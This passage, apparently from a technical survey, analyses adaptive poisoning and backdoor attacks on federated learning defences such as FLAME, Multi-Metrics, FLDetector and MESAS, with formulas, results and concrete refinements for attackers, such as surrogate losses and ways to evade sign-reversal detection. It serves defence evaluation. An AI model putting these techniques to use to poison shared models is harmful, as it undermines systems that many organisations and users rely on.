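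The method chooses $c$ automatically, so that the penalty initially equals the main loss:

$$c = \frac{2f}{\sum_j \max(0, h_j)^2}$$

This value grows without limit as the violations shrink, so Krauß and colleagues cap it at 10. For example, with a main loss of 0.5 and one violation of 0.06, the formula gives 278. At the cap of 10, the initial penalty is only 0.018, so enforcing the constraint depends mostly on the multiplier.

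Separate multipliers also don't fully solve the problem of scale. Each multiplier grows in proportion to its own violation, so a measure with very small values takes longer to have an effect. An evaluator can reduce this problem by dividing each violation by the width of that measure's honest range before training.

### How well the limits work in practice

Krauß and colleagues tested AutoAdapt in 2024 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The data were IID, and the backdoor made the model label green cars as birds. Each client trained for ten epochs, and the constraints applied from the eighth. Adding the constraints late suits a backdoor that affects few training examples, because even without them the poisoned model develops in much the same direction as the honest ones.

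The attack needed four to seven batches of training to meet limits on the cosine distance between the whole local model and the shared one. It needed five to 15 batches when limits on Euclidean distance were added. The hardest test set 28 constraints, with an upper and a lower limit on both distances for each of seven layers. Training took two to four epochs, and the attack fully met 26 constraints and narrowly missed the other two, leaving a total penalty of about 0.00001. The weighted loss left at least one layer outside its range in the layer-by-layer tests, even after the researchers had tried many values of $\alpha$.

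AutoAdapt took 20.5 seconds per client, compared with 229 seconds for a sweep of nine weights. Most of the saving comes from avoiding the sweep, since one run with a single weight took 25.5 seconds. The paper's headline fifteenfold speed-up applies when the constraints are in force for only one epoch. Krauß and colleagues also swap the names that Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave their methods, calling the weighted loss "train-and-scale".

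Uneven data slowed the attack, which needed up to three constrained epochs to meet all the limits. This surprised the researchers, because honest models differ more on such data and the permitted ranges are wider. They suggest that an effective backdoor also deviates more in this setting.

All 28 constraints apply to the malicious clients' own models rather than the final aggregate, so AutoAdapt is a step-by-step attack. The researchers checked only afterwards whether the backdoor survived aggregation, and in their tests it did. A simple clustering defence based on cosine distance discarded one honest model and admitted every malicious one, and the backdoor then worked on all triggered inputs. Krum and Multi-Krum selected only malicious models. The attack also got past FoolsGold.

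These defences are a fairly easy test of whether an attack can succeed just by meeting a defence's limits. With nine of 20 clients malicious, an attacker whose models all pass a filter supplies at least 45% of the average. An attacker with one or two clients might pass every check and still have too little influence on the average. Krauß and colleagues discuss how AutoAdapt could adapt to FLAME, but they did not test AutoAdapt against it.

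A malicious model can also meet AutoAdapt's limits and still fail a filter, because AutoAdapt compares each malicious model with the shared model, whereas many filters compare clients with one another. The researchers also found that adapted values tended to cluster at the edge of the permitted range, where several malicious clients might form a noticeable group. They suggest giving each of these clients a slightly different range.

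### Losses for FLAME and Multi-Metrics

Fenaux and colleagues built the defence's measures into the loss for their attacks on FLAME and Multi-Metrics, but used fixed weights. Their loss for FLAME is

$$L(w) + \frac{\alpha}{|C|}\sum_{w_c \in C}\big(1 - \cos(w, w_c)\big) + \beta \max(0,\, l - \lVert u \rVert)^2$$

$L(w)$ is the loss on ordinary and backdoored examples, $u$ is the malicious update, and $C$ is the set of honest models in the cluster that FLAME selects. The cosine term rewards a malicious model for pointing in the same direction as those models, which helps it enter the cluster. The last term penalises updates shorter than $l$, presumably FLAME's clipping length, because a shorter update would have less influence than clipping allows.

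The paper describes the attacker as minimising cosine similarity to the selected cluster, but minimising the paper's formula increases that similarity. An implementer should follow the formula, because lowering the similarity would make the attacker's model easier to filter out.

The formula compares whole models. Even opposite updates can produce models that point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine term can be very small. A value of $\alpha$ that works when comparing updates could therefore have almost no effect when comparing models. This is the scale problem that Krauß and colleagues describe.

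With two malicious clients out of 20, the attack reached an average success rate of 55.61% over three runs, just above the 50% threshold that Fenaux and colleagues use for success. This is weak evidence that two clients are enough, because a small change in the set-up or an unlucky run could bring the rate below the threshold. With eight malicious clients, the rate was 98.25%, which is strong evidence that eight are enough.

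The number of clients needed also varied with the task. On handwritten digits, FLAME withstood up to four malicious clients but failed against eight. The researchers sometimes had to move rejected updates towards nearby honest ones on this task. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed two malicious clients with IID data and four with non-IID data, so uneven data did not make FLAME easier to break in this case.

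A stronger attack on FLAME may exist, because $L(w)$ measures the backdoor in the attacker's own model, before the server clips the update, averages it with others and adds noise. An update three times the clipping length incurs no length penalty, but the server scales it down to a third of its length, and the backdoor may not survive. The text mentions reinforcing the backdoor against noise, but the formula contains no simulated noise. Computing $L$ on the model after clipping, averaging and noise would make the attack end-to-end.

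Multi-Metrics, a defence from 2023, compares every pair of client models by Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. It adjusts for the different scales of these measures and combines them into one score for each client. The server then averages the updates from the 30% of clients with the lowest scores, which is six out of 20.

Fenaux and colleagues' loss lowers the malicious clients' scores and raises the honest ones:

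$$\lambda L(w) + \bar{s}_{\text{malicious}} - \bar{s}_{\text{honest}}$$

The last two terms are the average scores that the defence gives to the malicious and the honest models, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The attacker can change honest clients' scores without touching their models, because each score depends on the model's distances to all the other models. The attack therefore accounts for a malicious update's effect on honest clients' scores, as well as whether the update looks normal on its own.

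The attack's success rate was 98.86% with four malicious clients and 99.30% with eight. The high rate with four makes sense because, if all four pass, they supply four of the six updates in the average. Two were not enough on IID data, and the researchers did not test three. On non-IID data, two were enough.

Multi-Metrics also weights the selected updates by the number of training examples each client reports. If one malicious client among the six claims ten times as many examples as each of the others, it receives two thirds of the total weight. Fenaux and colleagues point out that a selected client could use this weighting for model replacement. An evaluator should test the defence with equal weights as well, to separate this flaw from any weakness in the scoring.

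### Surrogates for sorting and clustering

The score in Multi-Metrics has a gradient, but the selection that follows has no useful one. The server either keeps an update or discards it, and a tiny change in the score usually doesn't change that decision. An attacker who differentiates the real selection therefore gets a gradient of zero and doesn't learn how to change the update. The median causes a similar problem because, with an odd number of clients, it equals one client's value. Its gradient is zero for every other client, even though a larger change by one of them could shift it.

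Fenaux and colleagues recommend a surrogate scoring function in such cases. Their loss for Multi-Metrics skips the sorting and uses the average gap between honest and malicious scores. This gap is a reasonable guide to which updates the server will select, but it doesn't determine the selection. For example, pushing one honest client's score from 5 to 50 raises the honest average considerably, but it doesn't free a place for the attacker if the server was already going to reject that client.

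A surrogate closer to the real step replaces the choice between keeping and discarding with a smooth weight:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(s_i - \tau)/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is client $i$'s score, $\tau$ is the cut-off and $T$ sets how gradual the change is. If a defence keeps the six lowest scores, the attacker can set $\tau$ halfway between the sixth and seventh, hold it fixed for one training step and then recompute it. The table shows the weights for a cut-off of 0.50.

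| Score | Real weight | Surrogate, $T = 0.05$ | Surrogate, $T = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The smaller $T$ follows the real step more closely but gives almost no gradient at 0.56. The larger $T$ gives a useful gradient there, but it puts the attacker's influence at 23% of an accepted update's when the real influence is zero. Training can then settle on an update that the server rejects. Attackers can start with a large $T$ and reduce it during training.

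Smooth weights also make an end-to-end objective possible. The attacker approximates the final aggregate by

$$\tilde a = \frac{\sum_i p_i u_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

and trains on the backdoor loss of the model $w_t + \eta \tilde a$. A malicious update then gets credit for its effect on the result, including its effect on the weights of other clients if the attacker differentiates their scores too. The attacker can keep AutoAdapt's constraints alongside this loss.

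Clustering is harder to imitate because moving one update can merge or split whole groups. For FLAME, the attacker runs the real clustering algorithm, treats the selected honest models as a fixed set $C$, and uses a loss that pulls the malicious model towards them. This approximation is good while the cluster stays the same. But malicious models influence which cluster forms, so the attacker should rerun the algorithm regularly and update $C$.

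Fenaux and colleagues also designed an attack that uses a surrogate for BART-FL, but they did not run it. BART-FL reduces updates to a few dimensions and then splits the clients into two clusters. The attacker minimises the distance of its updates from the honest centre in the reduced space, while a further term keeps the malicious models apart so that they do not look like copies of one another.

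Whichever surrogate the evaluator uses, they have to run the trained update through the real defence and judge it by the resulting aggregate. If the update succeeds against the surrogate but the real defence stops it, the surrogate may be a poor approximation, so the failure is only weak evidence that the defence is strong.

### A design for AlignIns

Fenaux and colleagues also designed an attack on AlignIns (2025), which filters updates by their direction using two tests. One compares the whole update with the current shared model. The other checks whether the signs of the update's largest parameters agree with the majority of clients. The server then clips the updates that pass.

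The attack works because the sign test ignores the smaller values in an update. Suppose an update is (0.9, −0.8, 0.3, −0.2), the majority signs across clients are (+, −, −, +), and the test checks only the two values largest in magnitude. Both match the majority, so the update passes, although its other two values have the opposite signs to the majority. In a model with millions of parameters, many small opposing changes can add up to a backdoor.

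The attacker therefore trains the largest parameters only on clean data and the rest on backdoored examples. It adds a term for the whole-update test and limits the update's length to the median length of the honest updates. It must also keep the backdoored parameters smaller than the clean ones, or the sign test would include them. The printed formula applies this size limit to the model's weights, but AlignIns ranks the parameters of the update, so an implementer should apply the limit to the update.

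Fenaux and colleagues left the experiment to future work because they expect that AlignIns can be broken as Krum and Multi-Metrics were. The design is plausible, but one malicious client was enough to break Krum, while Multi-Metrics took four. It is not yet known how many clients would break AlignIns, or how much of a backdoor fits into the smaller parameters, so the attack should not count as a successful break.

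### Adjusting the update by geometry

Yang and colleagues' attack on FLAME, described earlier, takes a finished model-replacement update and rotates it towards the average honest update, rather than training on the defence's measures.

Suppose the backdoored update is $g = (0, 2)$, the average honest update is $b = (1, 0)$, and the largest permitted cosine distance is 0.50. For simplicity, the attacker measures that distance from $b$ alone. Mixing the two gives

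$$g + \gamma(b - g) = (\gamma,\; 2 - 2\gamma)$$

The smallest $\gamma$ that meets the limit is about 0.54, which gives (0.54, 0.93). Rescaling this to the original length of 2 gives (1.00, 1.73). The update passes the test and keeps 87% of its component in the backdoor direction. Without the rescaling, it would keep only 46%. A filter that checks only the direction of updates cannot detect the rescaling.

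The attacker finds $\gamma$ by repeated halving, in at most about five steps. Yang and colleagues also solved for $\gamma$ directly, and the backdoor's success rate against FLAME on CIFAR-10 was 79% with both methods. More precise values of $\gamma$ are therefore unlikely to help much. A stronger attack would have to use updates outside this family.

FLAME was much less effective against this simple method than against an attack that does not adapt to the defence. On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 79% of triggered inputs, compared with 18% for a non-adaptive distributed backdoor attack, which divides the trigger among several clients. On small pictures of clothing, the rates were 95% and 1%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same as without an attack.

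At the same share of malicious clients, Fenaux and colleagues' more elaborate attack reached only 55.61% on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different models and prepared the backdoored update differently, so the result does not show that rotation is better, but it does suggest that an evaluator should try both. Rotation takes little computation and requires no weights, but it moves all parameters along one fixed path and can fail when a defence checks each layer separately. Constrained training can adjust layers independently and move the backdoor to parameters that the defence checks less closely. The rotated update is also a good starting point for constrained training because it already passes the direction test.

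## Attacking over many rounds with limited knowledge

Training lasts hundreds or thousands of rounds, and honest clients start each one from the model left by the previous attack, so they tend to repair the damage. An attacker who does less harm per round, but always in the same direction, can produce a worse final model than one who looks for the strongest update in each round. Working over many rounds also helps an attacker who cannot see the honest updates, because each published model gives clues about how the defence treated the last attempt.

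### How damage cancels out

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* measures this effect on handwritten digits with a trimmed mean, by counting how many parameters the attacker pushes in the opposite direction from the round before. In roughly the first 1,000 rounds, Fang and colleagues' attack reversed direction on about 10% of the parameters each round, and the model's error rate was high. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, it reversed direction on more than 40%, and the model recovered, even though the attacker saw every honest update throughout. This is probably because the attack always opposes the current honest change, which fluctuates in sign late in training.

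Reversals can greatly reduce how far a parameter moves over many rounds. Suppose a parameter moves one unit each round, and its direction reverses with a fixed probability. After 1,000 rounds, it is typically about 39 units from its starting point if that probability is 40%, and about 95 units away if it is 10%, compared with 1,000 units if the direction never reverses.

The measurement does not prove that reversals caused the recovery, since both could result from the honest clients' training stabilising. The same paper provides better evidence with its own attack, PoisonedFL, which never reverses direction.

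### PoisonedFL

Before training, the attacker draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for every parameter. These signs form a vector $r$ that stays the same in every round. If $\Delta_t = w_{t+1} - w_t$ is the change to the shared model in round $t$, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max \Big\lVert \sum_t \Delta_t \Big\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_t \Delta_t\Big) = r$$

A model that moves far enough in a random direction ends up guessing, so the attacker does not need to know which way honest training is going. It cannot solve the problem directly because it does not know the future updates. Instead, all its clients send the same update in each round:

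$$v_t = \lambda_t \,(y_t \odot r)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors parameter by parameter. The vector $y_t$ has length 1 and sets the relative sizes of the parameters, while $\lambda_t$ sets the overall size.

To choose $y_t$, the attacker estimates what honest updates look like. It takes the last change to the model, subtracts its own last update rescaled to the same length, and keeps the absolute values:

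$$y_t \propto \left| \Delta_{t-1} - \frac{\lVert \Delta_{t-1} \rVert}{\lVert v_{t-1} \rVert}\, v_{t-1} \right|$$

The overall size is $\lambda_t = c_t \lVert \Delta_{t-1} \rVert$, where $c_t$ starts at 8. The attacker uses a statistical test to decide whether to reduce $c_t$. If the defence had rejected every malicious update, the model's movement would be unrelated to $r$, and about half of the parameters would match the signs of $r$ by chance. The attacker counts the matches over the last 50 rounds. If the count is not significantly above half at the 1% level, the attacker multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

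For a model with a million parameters, a match rate of 50.12% is enough to pass this test. The test therefore detects only whether malicious updates have any influence, not whether a different size would do more damage. The size factor also never increases after it has been reduced, so an unnecessary reduction is permanent.

The main experiments used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and the server sampled 10% of clients per round. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing produces 90%. Its middle column shows the highest error rate among five earlier attacks in which the attacker saw every honest update.

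| Defence | No attack | Best of five attacks that see honest updates | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 53.5% | 90.0% |
| Norm clipping | 35.0% | 62.9% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 46.5% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 37.5% | 43.3% | 80.1% |
| FLCert | 37.9% | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| FLDetector | 34.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

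FLCert trains separate models on ten groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote. Across five datasets and eight defences, PoisonedFL did more damage than all seven earlier attacks in 32 of 40 cases. In two cases, an earlier attack did more damage than PoisonedFL. The larger of these two gaps was on the Purchase dataset with a trimmed mean, where Fang and colleagues' attack produced an error rate of 70%, compared with 54% for PoisonedFL.

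Seeing the honest updates may still help an attacker, despite these results. Each of the five attacks is planned one round at a time, and several were not designed for the defence they faced. For example, the experiments used Fang and colleagues' trimmed-mean attack against FLTrust and FLAME. No experiment gave PoisonedFL the honest updates, so nobody has measured how much a consistent attacker would gain from them.

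The researchers measured how much the single-round attacks lose when the attacker doesn't know the honest clients' updates. They had the attacker reconstruct training images from the models published in the first 40 rounds, then train on those images to imitate honest clients. On clothing pictures with median aggregation, the error rate without an attack was 20.6%. Fang and colleagues' attack raised it to 27.8% with the real honest updates and to 23.3% with imitations, so it lost almost two thirds of its effect. On digits with FLTrust, the error rate under the Min-Max attack fell from 12.6% with the real updates to 3.7% with imitations, close to the 3.4% without an attack.

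FLTrust's result is consistent with its guarantee that the final aggregate never opposes the server's own update. The model can still move at right angles to the server's update, and small movements in a constant direction add up.

The 80% error rate may not apply to the complete FLAME defence, because the paper describes FLAME only as a filter that compares whole models and mentions neither clipping nor noise. FLAME also resisted the attack better on Purchase, where PoisonedFL raised the error rate from 12% to 28% and the filter let through 44% of the malicious updates.

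Adjusting the size of the malicious updates matters mainly against defences that discard whole updates. When the attacker used a very large fixed size instead, the attack worked about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and clipping, but much less well against Multi-Krum and FLDetector. With 5% as many fake clients as honest ones, PoisonedFL still broke every tested defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

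PoisonedFL's clients never reverse the sign of a value in their updates from one round to the next, so a server can identify them by counting each client's reversals over recent rounds. The attacker can evade this count by reversing around 8% of the signs at random in each update and making the reversed values almost zero. When the attacker did this, detection failed completely and the attack still ruined the model. Giving more weight to large values would mostly remove the effect of these reversals on the count, but the researchers did not test this.

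The attack needs many clients, but its designers assume that a laptop can imitate large numbers of Android devices. If the server cannot recognise emulated phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate of the cost would be too high, because it assumes that the attacker compromises real ones. The designers accept that fake clients are much harder to introduce among verified banks or hospitals.

### Reading acceptance from the published model

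PoisonedFL's test checks only whether the model moved in the chosen direction. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor can use a more specific test, checking how the published model responds to the trigger. CHAMP (Chameleon Poisoning), the attack in *Stealth by Conformity* (September 2025), adjusts its camouflage according to that response.

In each round, the attacker splits its own data and trains six small reference models. It trains three on clean data and the other three on data in which it has backdoored 30%, 20% or 10% of the examples in one class. It runs all six on images containing the trigger and trains a classifier to distinguish the backdoored models' outputs from those of the clean models. It then applies this classifier to the published model's outputs. The signal $v_t$ is the fraction of these outputs that the classifier labels as backdoored.

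The attacker averages the signal over the last $k$ rounds to get $\bar v_t$ and trains its next model on

$$L_{\text{poison}} + (1 - \bar v_t)\, L_{\text{distance}}$$

The first term covers the poisoned training data, and the second, the camouflage term, penalises distance from the published model. If the signal averages 0.2, the camouflage term has a weight of 0.8, and the next update stays close to the published model. If the average rises to 0.9, the weight falls to 0.1 and the attacker can concentrate on the backdoor. The printed formula adds up $k+1$ rounds but divides by $k$, so the weight can become negative and reward conspicuous updates. Dividing by $k+1$ gives the correct average.

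The backdoor's success rate on the published model would be a simpler signal, but when the researchers tested it, it stayed low long after the server began accepting the updates. An attacker relying on it therefore keeps up the camouflage longer than necessary. The classifier detects earlier changes in the outputs.

The experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious. The data was IID, and every client took part in every round. The table compares CHAMP's attack success rate with that of ordinary data poisoning.

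| Defence | Clothing pictures, data poisoning | Clothing pictures, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, data poisoning | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| AlignIns | 0.2% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| Robust learning rate | 29.9% | 99.8% | 26.2% | 97.4% |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
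| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Geometric median | 99.8% | 98.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| FoolsGold | 98.8% | 98.6% | 47.0% | 47.5% |

Robust learning rate reverses the server's step for parameters that too few clients agree on. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. With plain averaging, data poisoning reached 99.2% on the clothing images and 50.6% on CIFAR-10.

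CHAMP gained most against defences that select whole updates, and little where data poisoning already worked. Results were mixed against the median and the trimmed mean, probably because these rules treat each parameter separately and the attacker cannot clearly tell from the published model whether they accepted an update.

The backdoor sometimes reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. Under Krum, accuracy on clothing pictures fell from 88.2% with data poisoning to 81.7% with CHAMP. Under robust learning rate, it fell from 92.3% to 87.7%. An operator might notice drops of that size.

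CHAMP needs no access to the aggregation rule, but the researchers chose the distance measure separately for each defence in the table. An attacker who didn't know the defence couldn't do this. On CIFAR-10, camouflage based on cosine similarity left the success rate below 4% against Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and AlignIns. For attackers who don't know the defence, the researchers recommend Huber loss, which is less sensitive to a few large differences. It matched the table's success rates against those four defences, but reached only 75% against robust learning rate and 34% against FoolsGold, which are 22 and 14 percentage points lower than in the table.

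The paper does not compare CHAMP with an attacker who sees the honest updates. Seeing them would probably help little against Krum, since CHAMP's backdoor already worked on every triggered image in CIFAR-10.

### Staying close to a predicted update

Some defences use the history of training as well. FLDetector assumes that an honest client's updates change in a predictable way as the model changes. For client $k$, it predicts

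$$\hat u_{k,t} = u_{k,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate, based on recent rounds, of how updates respond to changes in the model. Suppose a model has one parameter and a client's update is always $0.1 \times (5 - w)$. At $w = 2$ the client sends 0.30. If the model moves to 2.5, FLDetector lowers its prediction by 0.05, and the honest client sends exactly the predicted 0.25. An attacker who sent 0.30 and then −0.30 would miss its prediction by 0.55.

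In FLDetector, the server groups clients by their average prediction errors. If distinct groups emerge, it removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training. This works against attackers whose updates vary erratically between rounds, but a consistent attacker is easy to predict and so has small errors. In the PoisonedFL experiments, FLDetector classified every fake client as honest.

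A detector's mistakes can even make a defence worse. In those experiments, training after FLDetector used the median on the remaining clients. Min-Max raised the error rate on digits to 95% with this combination but only to 9% with the median alone, most likely because FLDetector removed so many honest clients that the malicious ones could control the median.

Khan and colleagues designed an attack specifically for FLDetector. The attacker computes the server's prediction for its own client and adds a perturbation $P$:

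$$v_t = v_{t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) + P$$

The length of $P$ equals the average prediction error across clients, and its direction is one of the harmful directions that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed. The malicious client's error is then about as large as a typical client's, so its score does not stand out.

The small perturbations can accumulate because each prediction starts from the update the client last sent. If $P$ has length 0.05 and keeps the same direction, 100 rounds add 5 units to the malicious update without raising its score. A filter that compares clients within the same round might catch this drift.

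The table gives the results with 20% malicious clients. FEMNIST contains characters from real writers, so its clients' data are naturally non-IID.

| Data | FedSGD: malicious clients missed | FedSGD: honest clients flagged | Federated averaging: malicious clients missed | Federated averaging: honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Clothing pictures | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
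| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

False alarms also help the attacker. On digits with FedSGD, FLDetector would remove 36 of 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones, raising the malicious share from 20% to 31%. The detector did best on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD when 5% or 10% of clients were malicious. It caught all of the malicious clients in both cases, but also flagged 21% and 37% of the honest ones, respectively.

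On FEMNIST, FLDetector flagged no clients at any share of malicious clients from 5% to 20%. This is weak evidence of the adaptive attack's strength, because FLDetector also missed every malicious client when Khan and colleagues only added noise to the clients' images or labels. They attribute the failure to the large differences between honest clients. The results on digits and clothing pictures are better evidence for the attack, since FLDetector caught the noisy clients there with no false alarms.

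Khan and colleagues usually assume that the attacker sees all the honest updates, and they do not report how much less effective the attack is without them. Miss rates also do not measure how much harm the undetected malicious clients do. The researchers examined that harm only for FedRecover, which tries to reconstruct a clean model after a detector has identified the attackers. On FEMNIST, when the detector missed 30% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 30% of honest ones, FedRecover reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack.

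### Learning an attack by trial and error

Each of these attacks follows a rule that its designers worked out by hand. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program finds by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. The attacker builds a simulator of the server, its defence and the honest clients, then trains a policy, a function that chooses the next malicious update based on the current state of the model.

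The reward is the increase in the model's loss between one attack and the next. If $f$ is the loss and $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_H$ are the rounds at which the attacker gets a turn, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \big[f(w_{t_{j+1}}) - f(w_{t_j})\big] = f(w_{t_H}) - f(w_{t_0})$$

The starting loss is fixed, so maximising the total reward means maximising the final loss. The reward also accounts for any reduction in loss that honest clients make between attacks. An update that raises the loss by 0.8 gives a reward of 0.1 if honest clients lower it by 0.7 before the attacker's next turn, whereas one that raises it by 0.3 gives a reward of 0.2 if they lower it by 0.1.

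The attacker knows the aggregation rule, the learning rate and the number of clients, but does not see the honest updates. To imitate honest clients, it reconstructs images from changes in the published model. It looks for images whose gradient points in the same direction as the observed change, cleans them up and adds them to the real data it holds.

A neural network has too many parameters for the policy to choose each one separately, so Li and colleagues have it choose at most three numbers: how many training steps to take towards higher loss, how much to enlarge the result, and how closely to follow the normal direction of training. The policy sees only the last hidden layer and the number of malicious clients the server has sampled.

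The experiments tested the learned attack over 1,000 rounds with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server sampled 10 clients per round. On handwritten digits, accuracy under Krum fell to about 10% soon after the attack began. Under a two-step defence that clips updates and then takes the median, it fell to about 50% on average. The learned attack did more damage than Fang and colleagues' attack and the inner product manipulation attack, although both of those used the honest clients' updates. In one run against the two-step defence, the server sampled five malicious clients at around round 200. Accuracy fell sharply under every attack, but stayed low afterwards only under the learned one.

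Li and colleagues also bound how much reward the attacker can lose because its reconstructed data differ from the real data:

$$2H\varepsilon\delta\,\big[(L+L_v)L_z\eta + 2L\big]$$

Here $H$ is the number of attack rounds, $\varepsilon$ the share of honest clients, $\delta$ the largest distance between the attacker's estimate and any honest client's data, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The constants $L$, $L_v$ and $L_z$ limit how abruptly the loss, the best achievable reward and the gradients can change. The paper concludes that the loss grows only with $\sqrt{H}$ if the learning rate shrinks as training gets longer. This is true of the first term, but the second, $4LH\varepsilon\delta$, still grows in proportion to $H$. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

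The experiments show more directly how much missing knowledge weakens the attack. On digits, the full method held accuracy to less than 10%, while an attacker who skipped the image reconstruction and used only its own data held it to at most about 20%. Against FLTrust on handwritten characters, an attacker who knew the server's clean data lowered accuracy to about 50%, while one who did not had little effect. But when 30% of the server's data came from a single class, the attack without that knowledge did substantial but unstable damage.

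Reducing the policy's choices to a few numbers also weakens the attack. In a supplementary test, Li and colleagues used a network with only 28 parameters, small enough for the policy to set each one. Accuracy under FLTrust stayed at 100% when the policy chose two numbers but fell to 69% when it chose all 28. Under clipping combined with the median, accuracy was 88% with two numbers and 69% with all 28.

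The learned attack takes far more computation than the others. On the simpler image tasks, reconstructing data took up to two hours and training the policy up to eight hours on one graphics processor. The researchers assumed that each federated round lasts 72 seconds, so 1,000 rounds take 20 hours, which gives the attacker enough time to learn a policy while federated training continues. On CIFAR-10, training the policy alone took about 20 hours, and they skipped the reconstruction because it was too slow. Once the attacker has a policy, producing an update takes about six seconds, similar to the time Fang and colleagues' attack takes on digits. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* extends the approach to backdoors, again training the policy in a simulator.

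Defenders have adopted the same tools. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes AdaAggRL, in which the server reconstructs data from each client's updates and checks whether they resemble the client's earlier data and those of other clients. A learned policy turns these similarities into client weights, and repeated suspicious behaviour lowers a client's weight further. AdaAggRL lengthened each round by 21% on digits and 50% on CIFAR-10. It also requires the server to roughly reconstruct data that federated learning is supposed to keep private.

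AdaAggRL relies on the observation that data reconstructed from honest clients stay similar over time, while those from malicious clients vary irregularly. The observation is based on four attacks, including the one by Li and colleagues but not PoisonedFL. An adaptive test should therefore include an attacker who keeps their reconstructed data similar from round to round.

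## Whether adding a different kind of step closes the gap

An attacker who can simulate a defence can usually find an update that gets past a filter or a robust average. Some defences, such as MESAS, aim to prevent this by checking so many properties of an update that changing it to pass one check makes it fail another. Hammer and Anvil, by Fenaux and colleagues, instead fine-tunes the model after the filter or average to remove the effects of whatever got through.

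### Six measures that pull against each other

*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) describes MESAS (short for Metric-Cascades), a filter that runs before plain averaging. The filter computes six measures for each client, both for the whole model and for each layer.

| Measure | What the server computes |
|---|---|
| COS | Cosine distance between the client's model and the current shared model |
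| EUCL | Length of the client's update |
| COUNT | Number of parameters that the client increased |
| VAR | Variance of the parameters in the client's model |
| MIN | Smallest non-zero change to any parameter |
| MAX | Largest change to any parameter |

The server then repeats a loop:

1. For each measure, it finds the median over all clients and splits the clients into those above and those below it. If everyone is honest, the two groups should lie at similar distances from the median. Three statistical tests compare the groups' mean distance, variance and overall distribution. A fourth check looks for single values more than three standard deviations from the mean.
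2. If any test gives a significant result, the server splits that measure's values into two clusters and marks the clients in the smaller one.
3. After going through all the measures, it discards every marked client and starts again with the rest. It stops when no test is significant.

Each measure is meant to detect differences that others miss. If the current model is (10, 0), the updates (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same length and produce models at the same cosine distance from it, so EUCL and COS are the same for both. COUNT differs because the first update increases one parameter and the second increases none. Similarly, an attacker who corrects an unusual variance by adding a few extreme values will change MAX.

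Three of the measures are also hard to train against. COUNT depends only on the signs of the changes, so its gradient is zero. MIN and MAX each depend on a single parameter, and when training corrects that parameter, another becomes the extreme.

### The adaptive test of MESAS

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS with an attacker who knows the defence and adds one loss for each measure:

$$\alpha L_{\text{main}} + (1-\alpha)(\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \dots)$$

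The attacker sets each factor $\lambda$ once, at the start of training, so that every scaled loss begins equal to the largest loss. If the main loss is 10 and two of the others are 1 and 0.0001, the factors for those two are 10 and 100,000. Recomputing the factors during training worked less well, and an established method for balancing several objectives produced broken models.

The attacker matched honest values of COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX at the same time, but VAR and COUNT then exposed the malicious models. In a few experiments it also matched VAR, though accuracy fell sharply, and it never matched COUNT.

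The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients. After 50 honest rounds, nine of the clients acted maliciously in a single round. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after that round.

| Attack | Plain average | Krum | FLAME | FLTrust | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the attacker's data poisoned | 42.9% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 23.1% | 1.9% |
| 30% poisoned | 62.0% | 96.0% | 88.4% | 49.7% | 2.0% |
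| 10% poisoned, update lengths matched to honest ones | 83.7% | 89.9% | 84.5% | 74.7% | 1.9% |
| 10% poisoned, clients missing whole classes | 77.4% | 89.1% | 79.2% | 81.6% | 2.4% |

MESAS did far better than the other defences here, including on very uneven data. It also worked on traffic signs and on a language model that classifies film reviews. However, none of the attacks in the table is designed to match all six measures, so these figures measure how well MESAS works against attacks aimed at simpler defences. The evidence that it resists an attacker who targets it directly is the failed attempt to match COUNT.

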